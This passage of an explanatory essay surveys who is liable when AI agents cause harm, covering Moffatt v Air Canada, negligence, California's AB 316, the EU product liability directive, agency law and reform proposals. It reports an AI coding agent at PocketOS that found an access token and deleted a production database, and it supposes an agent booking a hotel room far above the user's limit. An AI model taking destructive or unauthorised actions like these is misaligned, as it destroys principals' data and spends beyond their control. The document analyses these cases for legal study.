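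Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and he rejected the argument because the chatbot was just part of the company's website. He found that Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and had not done so. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money, so the tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

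The decision does not bind other courts, and the facts were simple. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the parties did not dispute any other company's share of the blame. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so a company that does produce its terms may have a stronger defense.

### Negligence

Moffatt won under a branch of negligence law. A claimant in negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

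US courts sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a second backup would cost a company $600 a year, the chance of losing its main database is 1 in 500 a year, and the loss would be $1 million. The expected loss is $2,000 a year, so the company should pay for the backup. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the formula shows how failing to prevent an unlikely accident can still be negligent.

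The law usually requires that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events, so Matthias's point about unpredictable machines matters less here than in the debate about blame.

To decide causation, courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. In the refund example, a change by any one of the bank, the payment team or the ledger team would have prevented the loss, so this test does not single out one of them. If the bank and the ledger supplier were outside companies, a court would also have to decide what each had agreed to do, and might then divide the loss by fault. A simpler remedy for the shop may be to ask the customer to return the extra $320. People who receive money by mistake generally have to give it back, even if nobody was careless.

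### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a claim, such as one for negligence, by saying that the AI acted on its own. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

The practical effect is probably small. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which the defence had succeeded. It cites *Moffatt* as an attempt, but the news report it quotes wrongly attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. The phrase was Rivers's description of the airline's argument. One supporter also acknowledged that the bill does not make a claimant's case easier to prove.

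TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which represent businesses, feared that the bill would exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text protects such evidence. A company may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, though it may not argue that the agent acted autonomously. Both arguments could rest on the same facts, so courts will have to decide how far the foreseeability argument can go.

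### Strict liability for defective software

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation even if it was careful. The claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly extends strict liability to software, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet.

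EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies to products that companies place on the market from that date. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, and 12 other countries had drafts. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older rules for a while.

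Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after its release and how other products may foreseeably affect it. The directive's introduction adds that if a manufacturer designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. The maker of a learning lift therefore could not escape liability just by pointing out that the lift had changed its own settings.

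The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after the claimant has presented a plausible case.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. Someone hurt by an AI system would not have to explain how it works internally. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The defendant can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, although countries may restrict this defence.

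The directive protects only people, not companies, and it covers only certain losses:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| An injury from a machine that a defective agent controls | Yes |
| A family's deleted photographs | Yes, unless the family can restore them at no cost |
| Damage to a freelancer's laptop, used for work and at home | Yes |
| Deleted files that the freelancer uses partly for work | No |
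| A company's deleted booking records | No |
| Four extra refunds of $80 | No |

The refunds are a *purely economic loss*, a loss of money that does not result from injury or property damage. So is the cost of the meeting Matthias's executive missed because of the lift. Negligence law in many countries also restricts claims for such losses, partly because one mistake can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. Moffatt's loss was purely economic too, but courts make an exception when somebody reasonably relies on careless information.

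### Agents that are not legal persons

The law of agency, which covers people such as estate agents who act for a principal, includes rules about delegation. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of US law that judges often consult, an agent may appoint a sub-agent only with authority to do so, and is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does.

The rules of agency law assume that every agent is a legal person. An AI orchestrator can't compensate its principal for a sub-agent's mistake, because it has no money and nobody can sue it. The Restatement of Agency treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The law therefore treats an orchestrator with 20 sub-agents more like one complicated tool than a team of 21 agents. If the chain of delegation reaches another company's agent, a legal relationship between the two companies may affect who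 is liable.

The law is less clear on when a user must honour an AI agent's promises. A human agent can bind a principal through *actual authority*, which the principal gives expressly or by implication, or through *apparent authority*, where the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. Suppose a user sets a limit of $150 a night, and an AI agent books a room for $900. The hotel might argue that the user had given the agent a credit card and let it make bookings. *Agentic AI Part II*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, suggests that the answer would depend on the authority the user gave, how they set up the agent and what confirmations it required, but says there are no settled answers yet.

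Krook points out that AI agents also involve the model's developer, a party missing from the usual relationship. The developer limits what the agent will do, so the agent works under the developer's instructions as well as the user's.

### Duties before anything goes wrong

The EU's AI Act gives companies duties in advance and enforces them mainly through fines. It does not set out who must compensate a victim. Its strictest rules for AI systems cover *high-risk* uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must manage its risks, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Component suppliers must give the provider the information it needs.

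A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The delay could also affect compensation, because claimants can't yet use a breach of these duties to make a court presume that a product was defective. An agent that writes code, like the one at PocketOS, would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

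Separate duties apply to the developers of general-purpose models. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the stricter ones depend on a model's computing power and capabilities as well as on how people use it. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on these developers since 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, explains in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

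Singapore published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access, make named people accountable, test and monitor agents, and train users. The framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself an offence. A court could still treat it as evidence of what a careful company does, which might help with the lack of accepted standards described in the previous section.

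### If the PocketOS data had stayed lost

Railway recovered the database that an agent had deleted at PocketOS. If the data had stayed lost and this had cost a car rental firm $50,000, liability would depend on the contracts and the jurisdiction, but the general rules give some idea of each party's position.

The rental firm's customers would have the simplest claims. A driver who had paid for a car but did not get one could usually claim a refund or damages from the firm, even if the firm had never heard of the agent, because liability for breach of contract generally does not require fault.

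The rental firm would then seek damages from PocketOS, the deployer. PocketOS appears to have been careless, since it left a powerful access token in a file the agent could read and had no recent backup with another company. Under California law, PocketOS could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously. But software contracts often limit damages to the fees a customer has paid in the past year. Under such a limit, a firm that paid $500 a month would recover at most $6,000 of its $50,000 loss. The firm could try to avoid the limit by suing for negligence outside the contract, but lost bookings are a purely economic loss, which negligence law often does not cover, and courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

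PocketOS could in turn claim against Railway, the cloud provider. It would have good evidence of causation, because a delay before permanent deletion would have saved the data. Railway already offered such a delay on its website. Railway would reply that it had received a valid token and had warned customers that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. A court would probably look first at the contract between them, especially any promise about backups and any limit on damages.

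The liability of Cursor, the tool maker, would depend largely on whether its approval requests were on. If PocketOS had switched them off, Cursor could blame that choice. If they were on and the agent ran the command anyway, PocketOS would have a much stronger argument that the tool had failed. The outcome of the claim could therefore depend on a record of the settings at the time.

Anthropic, the model developer, would be the hardest to sue, even though its model generated the command. PocketOS used the model through Cursor, so it might have no contract with Anthropic for that use. To prove negligence, PocketOS would have to show that a careful developer would have released a safer model, and there is no accepted standard for how rare such mistakes should be. It would also have to show that the safer model would not have deleted the volume. Experts could test this by rerunning the task many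 times with both models, but they would need the original instructions and settings.

The new EU directive would not help the rental firm or PocketOS, because the data was professional. It could help a family if a similar agent, sold in Europe after the new rules take effect, deleted their only copies of their photographs. If the model was a defective component of the agent, the family could seek full compensation from either the seller or the model developer, and whichever paid could try to recover a share from the other. Neither could use a contract to exclude its liability to the family. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the seller's design of the agent or instructions for the model. The developer's liability for the same mistake therefore depends heavily on what kind of data the agent deletes.

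Contracts can also leave the loss with an ordinary customer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. The directive would not change this, because it does not cover lost money.

### Whether existing law is enough

Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, argues in *They can book trips and manage work projects* that the law can deal with many of AI agents' mistakes, but sees harder questions when delegation becomes loss of control. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues more fully that AI mostly fits traditional liability law. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) adds that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people assume. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises Herbosch's position as a call for targeted refinements.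 On this view, AI poses distinctive problems only in complex systems and in systems that benefit people other than those who pay for them.

By contrast, Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. Other critics focus on long delegation chains. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts a model that drafts an email, which the user reads before sending, with an agent told to book the cheapest flight to a conference. The agent makes many decisions that the user never sees. In Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says that nobody may be able to reconstruct the decisions if an agent divides work among thousands of sub-agents.

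The PocketOS case partly supports both views. Existing law offers a possible claim against each party, and a court could hear these claims without a new theory of machine responsibility. However, the rental firm might recover only a small part of its loss, and the model developer would probably pay nothing.

Whether that is a gap depends on what liability is for. The limits on damages and on purely economic loss also apply when a human employee deletes a database. Someone who thinks businesses should protect themselves through contracts and insurance may accept the result, but those who want liability to encourage safer models will be more worried, because the developer may be best placed to reduce the risk for thousands of customers at once. The difficulty of proof in a long chain is a stronger reason for reform, since a victim with a valid claim may still lose for lack of evidence.

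### Proposals for reform

The most direct proposal is to hold model developers liable for their models as manufacturers are for their products. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a bill for US states that would do this for the most advanced models, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. Developers and other companies in the supply chain could each be liable for the whole loss. When deciding whether a model was defective, courts would consider its control mechanisms, safety protocols and testing before release. The exception for altered models could cause many disputes, because companies often adapt models and connect them to new tools.

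Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, objects more generally that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Society relies heavily on developers to discover these risks, so Ramakrishnan wants regulators or independent experts to check their work in advance. The objection seems strongest where liability depends on what a company knew. The EU directive weakens the incentive to stay ignorant because it assesses defects against the best available knowledge, not the manufacturer's own. But a company might still avoid research that could produce documents for a claimant to use against it.

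In Europe, much of the debate concerns a separate AI liability directive that the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. It would have made fault easier to prove in claims under national law, including some that the product directive doesn't cover. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the Act's fines go to the authorities, and a victim needs another law to claim compensation.

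An online proposal, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would make whoever runs a model liable for everything it does. If Google ran another company's open model on its own hardware, Google would be liable. This rule would be simple to apply and would stop companies from avoiding liability by using open models. It could also make a cloud provider liable for harm from a reckless instruction by a customer it had no practical way to monitor. The proposal extends to corporate criminal liability, which would need strong justification if nobody at the company had been careless.

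Krook suggests strict criminal liability for users when the risk is common knowledge, and for developers in cases of serious public harm. This would close some gaps in liability, but it would also allow courts to convict people who lacked a guilty mind.

interface, a European think tank, points to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which it says shifts liability from a car's occupant to its makers once the car can drive itself to a certain standard. The comparison is less useful for general-purpose agents. Regulators can test whether a car drives safely on public roads, but an agent might book flights in the morning and edit a database in the afternoon.

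Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain instead take medieval English animal law as their model. They would classify AI systems by how much risk the systems pose and whether an identifiable person or organisation can be held responsible for them. Low-risk systems with clear owners resemble pet dogs, and riskier ones resemble dangerous dogs that need closer regulation. Low-risk systems without a clear owner, such as an open model that thousands of people have modified, resemble foxes. Dangerous systems that nobody controls resemble wolves. An agent's category can change quickly, though, as it did at PocketOS when the agent found the token.

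Srinivasan (2026) criticises AB 316 and the AI Act for assuming a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, and proposes that lawmakers require systems to keep traceable records. These records would help with proof under almost any liability rule. Keeping them would cost money and raise privacy concerns, and would not change which losses can be compensated. In the PocketOS example, the rental firm could still be left with $6,000 even if a perfect record showed exactly how the agent deleted the data.
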